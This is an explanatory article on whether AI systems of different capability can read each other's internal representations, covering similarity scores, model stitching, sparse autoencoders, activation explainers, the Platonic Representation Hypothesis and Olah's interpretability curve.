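# Can AI systems of differing capability read each other's internal representations?

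## What it means for one AI system to read another's internal representations

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current chatbots and image recognisers, turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step until it produces an answer. The intermediate lists are the network's internal representations. A person or an AI system able to read another system's representations could check what that system has registered without relying on its answers. This check matters most when the two differ in ability, but expectations vary about how well it would work in that case. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which would make it easier for capable systems to read each other. Others expect a barrier beyond some level of capability,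 or expect systems to agree on broad categories but differ in the details. Testing any of these views requires a definition of reading, and researchers use several.

### Layers, vectors and coordinates

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds according to its weights (parameters adjusted during training), and passes a new list to the next layer. Such a list is called a vector, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. A representation is the vector that a model computes for a given input at a given layer. In a typical experiment, the researcher feeds n inputs to a model, records p numbers for each input at one layer, and stacks the results in a table of n rows and p columns. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) uses this format.

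Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate vector for every token at every layer, so comparing whole sentences requires selecting or combining these vectors. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion parameters. They used the last token's vector alone, joined the vectors of several tokens end to end, or averaged them. Averaging gave the closest match between English sentences and their Italian translations. The match was much closer in the central layers than near the input or output, so a claim that two models have similar representations means little unless it specifies which layers were compared.

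Two networks with the same design and training data still represent the same input with different numbers, because training starts from random weights. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives a small example in which a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into two numbers arranges the digits differently each time it is trained from scratch. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, observed that the angles between the vectors for different inputs stay the same from one training run to the next, even though the vectors themselves change.

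A line of algebra shows why the orientation of a model's internal vectors is arbitrary. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. Rotate x with a matrix Q, for which QᵀQ is the identity, and replace W by WQᵀ. The layer now computes WQᵀQx, which still equals Wx. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, applies this to a whole transformer, the standard language-model design. It rotates all the vectors that pass between the transformer's blocks and adjusts the weights to match, which leaves the output unchanged. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes one exception, a rescaling step called LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries and so singles out one direction. Apart from that exception, a model has infinitely many rotated versions that behave identically, and chance at the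 start of training determines which one results.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a single rotation of their internal vectors, which a researcher can learn from one batch of data. The evidence comes from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and covers models of equal size. If two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, no rotation can map one set to the other, so translating between them requires a more general mapping.

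### Four senses of "intelligible"

Mutual intelligibility is how well each of two systems can recover and use the content of the other's representations. Experiments on it measure four different things.

The least demanding sense of reading requires only that the two models represent the same inputs as similar. The experimenter measures how close the representations of different inputs are within each model, then compares the two patterns without aligning the models' coordinates. This measure is called representational similarity, and rotating either model's representation space doesn't change it.

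Translation also requires a fitted map that turns one model's vectors into the other's. This is usually an affine map, which multiplies a vector h by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b, giving hP + b. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) run the same text through two language models and choose P and b so that the translated vectors are as close as possible to those the second model computes.

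Use is judged by what the receiving model does with the other model's vectors. In stitching, the experimenter feeds one model's vectors, through a fitted map, into the later layers of another and measures how much worse the final output becomes. Steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour in a chosen way, allow a narrower test. Chen and colleagues obtained one by subtracting the average vector for tokens of one language, such as English, from the average for another, such as French. Adding the result moves a model's answers towards French. They then applied the affine map to this steering vector and tested whether it had the same effect in a larger model.

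Finally, description means that a person or an AI explainer can say in words what a vector stands for. Much of this work uses features, which are directions in a model's representation space that each track one recognisable property of the input. Anthropic (2025) describes features as interpretable building blocks of a model's computation. Since a vector mixes many features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate them. An SAE is a small network that converts a vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = σ(xWₑ + bₑ), where σ sets most entries to zero, and then rebuilds x as fW_d + b_d. Each row of W_d is the direction of one feature, and a reader can label it by looking at the texts on which it is active. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's individual neurons give as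 sparse a set of features as an SAE does.

With an AI explainer, the experimenter takes a shortcut by inserting the vector into a language model's input where a word would normally go and asking for a description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which tells the explainer that it is a meticulous AI researcher and asks for two or three snippets of text describing the vector's content.

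### Measuring agreement, and what the scores miss

Two scores dominate the study of agreement. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mKNN), in the version that Huh and colleagues use, starts from a list, for each input i, of the k other inputs closest to it in the first model, and a second list of the same kind for the second model. Writing Sᵢ and Tᵢ for the two lists, the score is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

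mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

The score is the fraction of nearest neighbours that two models share, and it runs from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues compare image models using each image's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) in a set of 1,000 images, so two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance. Calibration corrects a score for what unrelated representations would produce, and it matters a good deal when comparing models of different sizes.

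Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, uses every pair of inputs. Let X and Y be the two models' tables, with one row per input, after subtracting from each column its own average. In its linear form the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a more intuitive reading. Each model yields a table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, 1 for the same pattern and 0 for no relation. The two scores can disagree. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend towards convergence with CKA and chose mKNN instead, on the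 argument that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

An example with four inputs, dog, wolf, car and truck, shows what both scores can miss. Model A represents each input as a point on a plane. The first coordinate separates dog from wolf and car from truck, and the second separates animals from vehicles. Model B has the same representation rotated by 90 degrees. Model C keeps only A's second coordinate. Model D keeps both of A's coordinates but stretches the first tenfold.

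| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| wolf | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (10, 0) |
| car | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | 3 | (0, 3) |
| truck | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | 3 | (10, 3) |

For A and B, both scores equal 1, and the linear map that sends (x, y) to (−y, x) translates A into B without error.

Dog's nearest neighbour is wolf in both A and C, at distance 1 in A, where car is 3 away, and at distance 0 in C. The other three inputs also keep their nearest neighbours, so mKNN with k = 1 is exactly 1. To compute CKA, we first subtract each column's average. A's first column becomes −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, with squares summing to 1, and its second becomes −1.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5, with squares summing to 9. The two columns are uncorrelated, so XᵀX has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its norm is √82, or about 9.06. For C, YᵀY is 9 and YᵀX is (0, 9), whose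 squared norm is 81. The CKA score is therefore 81 / (9.06 × 9), or about 0.99.

But C assigns dog and wolf the same number. Any map from C, linear or otherwise, gives the same output for the same input, so no map can restore the difference between them. The best linear prediction of A from C still recovers 90 per cent of A's variance, but the missing 10 per cent contains everything that distinguishes dog from wolf.

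| Compared with A | mKNN (k = 1) | Linear CKA | Variance recovered, from A | Variance recovered, back to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 1 | 0.99 | 100% | 90% |
| D | 0 | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

With model D, the scores mislead in the opposite direction. A linear map converts D's representations into A's and back without loss, but the stretching has made car the nearest neighbour of dog, so both scores fall sharply. Kornblith and colleagues accept this consequence because they want an index that ignores rotation and overall scale but is sensitive to the relative size of different directions, which is consistent across trained networks and affects how they learn. A low score is therefore weak evidence that translation will fail. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports experiments in which researchers moved CKA to values chosen in advance while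 barely changing the models' behaviour.

CKA barely registers the loss in C because it squares variances. If a model has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances a and b, and a second model drops the one with variance a, the score is 1/√(1 + (a/b)²). *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that CKA depends on the square of the variance of the component that changes. Low-variance directions therefore have little effect on the score, even when much depends on them.

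Real networks do encode important information in low-variance directions. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, one depending on a simple property and the other on a complicated one. It answered both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the answers, the simple property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the complicated one for about 5 per cent. In a standard similarity analysis, this network looked very similar to one that had learned only the simple property. Networks trained only on complicated properties could even look less like one another than like networks trained on simpler ones. If the variances are in a ratio of ten to one, the formula above gives a CKA of 0.995 even when the complicated property is lost completely.

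CKA is similarly insensitive when applied to language models. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with those of least variance. CKA did not show a change larger than the ordinary difference between two training runs until 97 per cent of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier applied to the vectors, had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If weaker systems differ from stronger ones mainly in subtle distinctions, and these account for little of the variance, two systems can have a high similarity score even though the weaker one lacks those distinctions.

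### From translation to use, and from use to words

A fitted map can also drop information that the receiver's later layers depend on, even when it reproduces nearly all of a vector, because the squared error it minimises depends mostly on high-variance directions. Stitching reveals such failures, since the receiver's output gets worse.

Stitching can also succeed for the wrong reason. An experimenter may train the map only to produce correct final answers, without requiring the translated vectors to match the receiver's own. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that such maps can produce vectors far outside anything the receiver normally computes and still lead to good answers. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found a similar problem in small image networks, where stitches from a late layer of the sender to a much earlier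 layer of the receiver reached high accuracy. Presumably the late layer has already computed most of the answer, and the stitch only has to pass it on in a form that the receiver's remaining layers preserve. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that even a usable vector does not show that the two models rely on the same cues in the input. Maps fitted by matching the receiver's vectors directly, like those of Chen and colleagues, give better evidence that the receiver has read the sender's representations.

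Translating whole vectors between models also doesn't mean that their individual features correspond. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, trained SAEs on three image models and separately scored how well vectors translate from one model to another and how well features match one to one. SAEs trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation and 0.22 on matching. Those trained for matching scored 0.60 on matching and 0.14 on translation. In theory, either property implies the other under certain assumptions, but here SAEs trained for one scored much lower on the other. Matching matters for description because a label attached to a feature in one model carries over only if the second model has a counterpart. SAEs also have the bias towards large directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity,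 learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that SAEs learn by rebuilding the vector, which favours high-variance features and may neglect others that play an important part in the computation.

An AI explainer's familiarity with the model it is explaining can matter more than its general ability. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They graded each description by how well another model could use it to predict where in a text the vector would be active, with 100 meaning perfect correlation. On full internal vectors, a kind the explainers had not trained on, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 when explaining itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 when the map between the two models' vectors started from random numbers.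 It scored 33.8 when the researchers first fitted the map to align the vectors, which closed more than half of the gap. On SAE features, which all the explainers had trained on, the aligned 70B model nearly matched the 8B model, scoring 74.1 against 76.2 on a separate scale.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) narrows the gap further with a larger adapter. Its explainer, Qwen3-4B, answered questions about what passages of at most 64 tokens said, using only the vectors that another model had computed for them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the answers scored 0.369 for closeness in meaning to the correct ones, against 0.379 when Llama-3.1-8B read its own vectors. The adapter between the two models had about 240 million parameters and was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. With that much training and such short passages, the result shows that an outside model half the size can recover the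 gist and some facts, which is a modest form of reading. Explainers can also produce plausible answers without reading any vectors, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) treats separating the recovered information from the explainer's prior knowledge as a central problem. In the experiments with Qwen3-4B, a trained explainer that received no vectors still did much better than an untrained one on classification questions, but it fell well behind the full system on questions of fact.

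### Direction, capability and size

One model may be able to read another's representations better than the other can read its own. Similarly, if y = x², you can compute y from x, but you can't recover the sign of x from y. When one model is stronger, the obstacles depend on which model is reading. A stronger model may need detail that the weaker one never computed. In the other direction, the stronger model has computed the detail, but the weaker one may be unable to represent it, or its later layers may be unable to use it.

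Chen and colleagues translated vectors in both directions between pairs of related language models and ran each model on the other's vectors. Gemma-2-9B's prediction error rose by 39 per cent over its normal level when it ran on vectors from Gemma-2-2B, while the 2B model's error rose by only 8.3 per cent when it ran on vectors from the 9B model. Part of this difference arises because each increase is measured against the receiving model's own normal error. GPT-2-medium, running on vectors from GPT-2-small, had an error of 3.08, well above its usual 2.77 but almost equal to GPT-2-small's 3.07. The translation had lost almost nothing, but the larger model was limited to the distinctions present in the smaller model's vectors. Translating a model's vectors into the other model's space and back gives a cleaner comparison. This raised error by less than 1 per cent for the 2B model's vectors and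 by 13 per cent for the 9B model's, although some of the latter increase reflects the smaller model's shorter vectors.

mKNN and CKA give the same number whichever model comes first, so they cannot show such a difference. Acevedo and colleagues use a measure that can. It takes each input's nearest neighbour in one model and asks how far down the list of neighbours that input stands in the other. On English text, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b predicted each other equally well at intermediate depths, up to about the middle of the networks. In the second half DeepSeek-V3 predicted the smaller model far better than the reverse. That is a single pair of models, and the measure has a blind spot of its own: it looks only at the nearest neighbour, so it would find no asymmetry between models A and C.

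These comparisons pair large models with small ones, using size as a stand-in for capability, meaning measured performance. Huh and colleagues do measure performance. They count how many of 19 classification tasks each image model solves, and score language models by how well they predict text. Most studies report only parameter counts, which can differ from capability as a way of ranking models. The largest image model that Acevedo and colleagues tested, with 1.4 billion parameters, matched DeepSeek-V3's representations of image captions far less well than a model with about 300 million parameters did. In the experiments on answering questions from vectors, Qwen3-4B read Llama-3.1-8B better than it read Gemma-3-12B, and read the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 best of all. Bigger models also tend to train on larger, overlapping scrapes of the internet. In *Exploring Causes of Representational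 Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) varied how much small models' training data and tasks overlapped. They found that more overlap of either kind went with higher similarity, so shared data may partly explain a trend with size.

The absolute level of capability is also distinct from the gap in capability between two systems. If representations become unreadable past some level, then two equally strong systems above that level would be unable to read each other's. The claim that weak overseers cannot follow strong systems is about the gap, and could hold even when both models are far from the frontier, as all the language models above now are. Huh and colleagues sort image models into groups of similar performance and compare models within each group, which varies the level while keeping the gap small. An experiment that pairs one small model with increasingly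 large ones changes both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

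## The view that more capable systems grow alike inside

According to the convergence view, which representations work depends more on the world than on the learner's design, so systems that model the world well end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues gave the view its best-known form, drawing on a decade of experiments with image classifiers. AI alignment researchers had meanwhile reached a similar position by asking where concepts come from.

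### Interchangeable layers

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching by replacing the first layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with layers from other networks. The intact AlexNet misclassified 43 per cent of its test images. When it received another network's vectors directly, it misclassified over 99 per cent because the coordinates did not match. Adding a fitted linear map removed most of the added error. With only the first layer replaced, the error returned to 43 per cent. With the first five replaced, it was 50 per cent for layers from a network trained on the same photographs and 65 per cent for layers from one trained on pictures of places. The earliest layers were interchangeable, but later ones depended more on the task each network had learned.

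Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, described two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that differ in starting weights, design or task learn incompatible representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them. If the second scenario holds, giving a weaker network layers from a stronger one should improve it.

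That is largely what happened. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved one trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrower one, but not the other way round. Layers from networks trained mostly without labels also worked in a classifier trained on labelled photographs, though accuracy fell by up to about 5 percentage points. These were small image classifiers, and each stitch joined two networks of closely related design. Bansal and colleagues also trained the connecting maps to produce correct answers, which can work even when the representations don't match. When they stitched in an untrained network as a check, performance fell sharply, especially in the later layers, so the map was not simply learning the task by itself.

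### Concepts set by the world

The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar claim about concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the alignment researcher John Wentworth's work, defines it as the idea that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. *Alignment By Default* explains why they might. Most details of an object have no detectable effect on anything far away, because noise in between wipes them out. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but only its angle affects the rest of the gearbox. A system that keeps only such summaries can predict distant effects without storing enormous amounts of information, so learners of many designs may settle on the same summaries.

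Two models can make identical predictions while using entirely different internal concepts, an old philosophical obstacle to translation associated with W. V. Quine. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when translation is still possible. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable that makes them independent once its value is known. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

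Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium, any large chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict those of a distant one. Bob's variable must account for everything the two chunks have in common, including the temperature, so it must determine the temperature. The converse has a short proof. Bob could use X₁ as his hidden variable, because X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from X₁, and by the same reasoning from X₂.

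The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions do. It requires both agents to make the same predictions about the chosen observations, but a more capable agent is likely to predict many things better, so the guarantee covers only the observations on which the two agents' predictions match. Variables that meet both conditions do not always exist. Even when they do, the theorem establishes only that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. That function might not be affine, and the theorem puts no limit on how hard it is to find or compute.

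### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the Anna Karenina scenario, successful networks share a representation. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis adds that this shared representation is a statistical model of the reality behind the networks' data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Under the hypothesis, photographs and text are two sets of shadows, and a network that models either one well enough recovers the structure of what cast them.

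The argument relies heavily on comparisons across different kinds of data, because networks trained on the same data may grow more alike only because they are learning its quirks. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that agreement between networks trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and agreement between a language model and an image model is better still.

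*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, in which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading is enough for mutual intelligibility, because two systems can read each other if their representations match, even if those representations don't match reality.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why capable networks would converge. One is the multitask scaling hypothesis. Each task rules out representations that lack the information it needs, so the set of adequate representations can only shrink as tasks are added. They argue that training on internet-scale data has this effect, since predicting text of every kind amounts to a great many tasks.

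The set certainly shrinks, but its remaining members need not resemble each other. Tasks constrain what information a representation contains more than they constrain the distances between its points. Stretching a coordinate, as in model D earlier, changes which points are nearest neighbours, but if the next layer shrinks it back, the network performs every task exactly as before. More tasks are therefore a better reason to expect that a fitted map can translate between two systems than to expect high similarity scores.

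According to the capacity hypothesis, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation. If a given kind of training has a single best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and end up with different approximations. Two large networks can both express it, so they converge on it even if their designs differ. The argument assumes that a single optimum exists, that training finds it, and that different kinds of training have the same optimum or nearly the same one. But greater capacity also lets a network express more strange solutions. Huh and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, asking what would stop a model with a billion parameters from detecting dogs in some needlessly complicated way of its own.

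"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains this convergence partly through the simplicity bias hypothesis, that deep networks favour simple fits to their data and larger networks do so more strongly. Some of this preference comes from training techniques that penalise large weights or randomly switch off parts of the network, and some arises without them. For the preference to produce convergence, different designs must also favour the same simple solutions. A solution that is simple for one architecture may be awkward for another, so the argument is strongest for systems of similar design. A shared preference for simple properties could also raise similarity scores even if the systems represent complicated properties differently, because Lampinen and colleagues found that simple properties can account for most of a representation's variance.

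The arguments are stronger together than any one is alone. Training tasks rule out inadequate solutions, larger systems are better able to find good ones, and a preference for simplicity narrows down those that remain. This makes convergence plausible for large general-purpose systems with similar training, but it doesn't show how similar any two systems will become.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose an explanation that relies less on a single optimum. They treat a representation as a shared signal about which attributes an object has, combined with the model's own biases and noise from limited data. Stronger models usually train on more or cleaner data, so they have less noise and agree more. They found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The noise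 seemed to fall with the square root of a word's frequency, as in ordinary statistical estimation. If this is right, capable systems will read each other more easily on familiar subjects than on rare ones.

### Why images and text could give the same representation

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world that consists of a sequence of discrete events. Every event appears in each kind of data, as an image or as a piece of text. P(a) is the probability of an observation a, and P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time.

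The learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If a share q of its training pairs are genuine, then by Bayes' rule the odds that the pair (a, b) is genuine are

q · P(a, b) / [(1 − q) · P(a) · P(b)]

Taking the logarithm splits this into two parts:

log odds = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

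The first part is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance, zero when they are independent, and negative when they occur together less often. The second part is the same for every pair.

The learner assigns a vector f(a) to each observation and scores a pair by the inner product f(a)·f(b), which it gets by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Its training error is lowest when the score equals the log odds. With enough data and successful training, then,

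f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where c is a constant. The table of these inner products for all pairs is the model's kernel, so the kernel is a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant.

Now suppose each event produces exactly one image and one text, and no two events share an image or a text. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and the same is true of the two texts. The PMI values are therefore identical for events, images and texts, so the image model and the text model have the same kernel up to a constant.

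This would make translation easy. The constant cancels out of the squared distance between two vectors, f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), so any two events are the same distance apart in both models. Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift, so an affine map can turn one model's vectors into the other's without loss.

Much depends on the one-to-one assumption. Suppose spaniels and terriers each make up 5 per cent of observations and leashes make up 10 per cent. A spaniel and a leash occur together with probability 0.03, and a terrier and a leash with probability 0.01. The image model can tell the breeds apart. It learns a PMI of log(0.03/0.005), or 1.79, for spaniel and leash, and log(0.01/0.005), or 0.69, for terrier and leash. If the text uses only the word "dog" for both breeds, the language model learns a single PMI of log(0.04/0.01),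 or 1.39. It has one vector where the image model has two, the same loss as in model C earlier.

Huh and colleagues accept that real observations lose information. They ask whether words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express a belief in free speech. Their proof also requires vectors with the right inner products to exist. They show that such vectors exist if each event recurs near itself far more often than chance would predict and the PMI values between different events are nearly equal. The required recurrence grows as e^(Nδ), where N is the number of distinct events and δ is the spread of those values, so δ must shrink as N grows. They call the condition somewhat strict and doubt that convergence needs an exact fit.

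The form of training matters too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that learners with different contrastive objectives agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. The derivation does not cover next-token prediction, which is how chatbots begin their training, although Huh and colleagues cite related results for predictive learners. The derivation also describes only an endpoint, so it does not show how capable a system must be to come close, or whether every improvement brings it closer.

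Huh and colleagues checked the theory on real data by comparing layouts of colours derived from images and from text. For images, they counted how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs. For text, they used the vectors that two language models compute for 20 colour words. Both layouts roughly matched human judgements of which colours look alike. Colour suits the theory unusually well, since it appears constantly in both photographs and descriptions.

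### The experiments

In the larger experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs. They counted a model as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78. Models that solved more tasks shared more nearest neighbours with each other, while the weak models varied widely.

The choice of models complicates this result. Forty-nine of the 78 used the same small design, ResNet-18, and the same training method, but each was trained on a different set of images, some of them synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers, some very large, trained by several well-known methods. A network trained only on artificial patterns is likely to do badly on tasks with photographs and also to represent photographs oddly. The ranking by tasks solved therefore probably reflects, in part, how closely the training images resembled ordinary photographs.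 That fits the hypothesis that learning about the same world makes models more alike, but it doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

The comparison of language and vision is the more striking test because the two kinds of model had no training data in common, except for CLIP models, which trained on images together with captions. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to 11 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, then computed mKNN with 10 neighbours. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was almost linear. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP models scored higher than the other vision models, but lost some of that advantage after further training on image classification alone.

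The highest score was only 0.16, which means the best pair of models shared about 1.6 of an image's 10 neighbours, compared with 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences. A score this low gives little reason to expect that one model could recover the details of what the other represents.

The score also depends on how the authors computed it. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest result, which favours models that offer more chances of a match. They averaged the language model's vectors over all tokens, after finding no strong agreement when they used only the last token. Shi and colleagues report that later calibration preserved the trend in shared neighbours but largely removed it for CKA. They consider convergence of the whole geometry an open question. *What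 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the trend flattens as the test requires closer agreement on distances.

The choice of data is also disputed. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who has advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He pointed out that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people encounter in the world is hard to translate into another medium. Phillip Isola, the senior author, replied in effect that scientists look for what is universal, and that he finds cases of convergence more informative than cases without it. That is a reasonable way to search for a law, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know how often one system will misread another, because for that purpose the failures matter as much as the successes.

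Similar representations also appear outside vision and language. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven leading models that predict how atoms interact. Despite differences in design and training data, the models organised atomic environments in strikingly consistent ways, and the researchers could stitch parts of their representations together. This supports the idea that models of the same subject develop similar structure, but it shows only that good models are similar, not that similarity increases with capability.

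### What the view predicts for unequal systems

Huh and colleagues argue that if two systems have similar representations, a simple function should be enough to translate between them, and that it may be possible to find one without paired examples. Translation should therefore become easier as both systems improve. Two very capable general-purpose systems would be best able to read each other's representations, even if different companies had built them from different data.

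"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that when two systems are unequal, the poorer representation can align with the richer one only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. The paper offers this as a starting point for a more refined hypothesis and does not prove it. A preliminary test supports the part about information. A language model shortened detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and representations of the longer captions aligned better with vision models' representations of the same images.

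The cap leads to testable predictions. If a weak system improves while a strong one stays the same, their agreement should rise. If only the strong one improves, agreement may rise for a while but should then level off near the weak system's limit. It should not fall, as people who expect very capable systems to develop alien concepts predict it eventually will. Translation should also recover more of the weak system's content from the strong one than the reverse. Bansal and colleagues' result with wide and narrow networks fits this pattern.

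Even if the hypothesis is entirely correct, a weak overseer can't read everything in a strong system. A person or a small model would recognise only the parts they can represent, much as the caption "dog" doesn't distinguish a spaniel from a terrier. The convergence view suggests improving the reader, and gives some reason to expect that this would help. It is unclear how serious the limit is in practice. Huh and colleagues note that CLIP, whose training rewards only what images and captions share, still does very well on many purely visual tasks.

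### Where convergence might not reach

The argument from many tasks applies only to systems that perform many tasks. Huh and colleagues suggest that a program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. A specialized system can also rely on shortcuts unconnected to any general model of reality, and these may be more efficient. They expect such shortcuts to matter more if limits on energy and computing power slow the growth of general systems. They also say that robotics has not shown comparable convergence so far, partly because slow and expensive hardware restricts training data.

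The limitation most relevant to future systems is that models may converge because their makers share goals and tools, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designers often aim for human-like reasoning and performance, and they favour methods that run well on the available chips. The main comparisons cannot settle whether this is the cause, because their models come from a narrow range of designs. The language models in the comparison with vision date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than the systems of 2026. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other and trained ones only 0.612. This is a reason to take the concern seriously, because it shows that a shared architecture can produce a high similarity score before the models have learned anything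 about the world.

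## The view that a barrier appears beyond some level of capability

According to the barrier view, AI systems may become easier to read as they improve, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, a system relies on concepts that its reader doesn't have. A concept here is any category or quantity that a system uses to sort or predict things, such as "tree" or "temperature". The view comes mainly from a rough graph by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and a more sweeping claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Olah and Yudkowsky disagree about how capable a system must be before the barrier appears.

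### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger (2019) described the graph in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation and might not match Olah's beliefs. In the graph, models' interpretability to people falls, rises and falls again as the models become stronger.

Interpretability starts high because people can understand very simple models. Linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each input counts. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand. Olah's theory, in Hubinger's account, is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes instead. A network too small to represent "dog" might combine fur texture with the presence of grass.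 With more capacity, the concepts become crisper, and Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that are just as crisp but alien to people.

Hubinger himself also suggested that the final fall was just an artifact of using a human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person whose abilities AI assistance has extended, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high level. If so, the fall reflects how much the overseer differs from the model being interpreted, and another AI could be familiar with a concept that is alien to a person.

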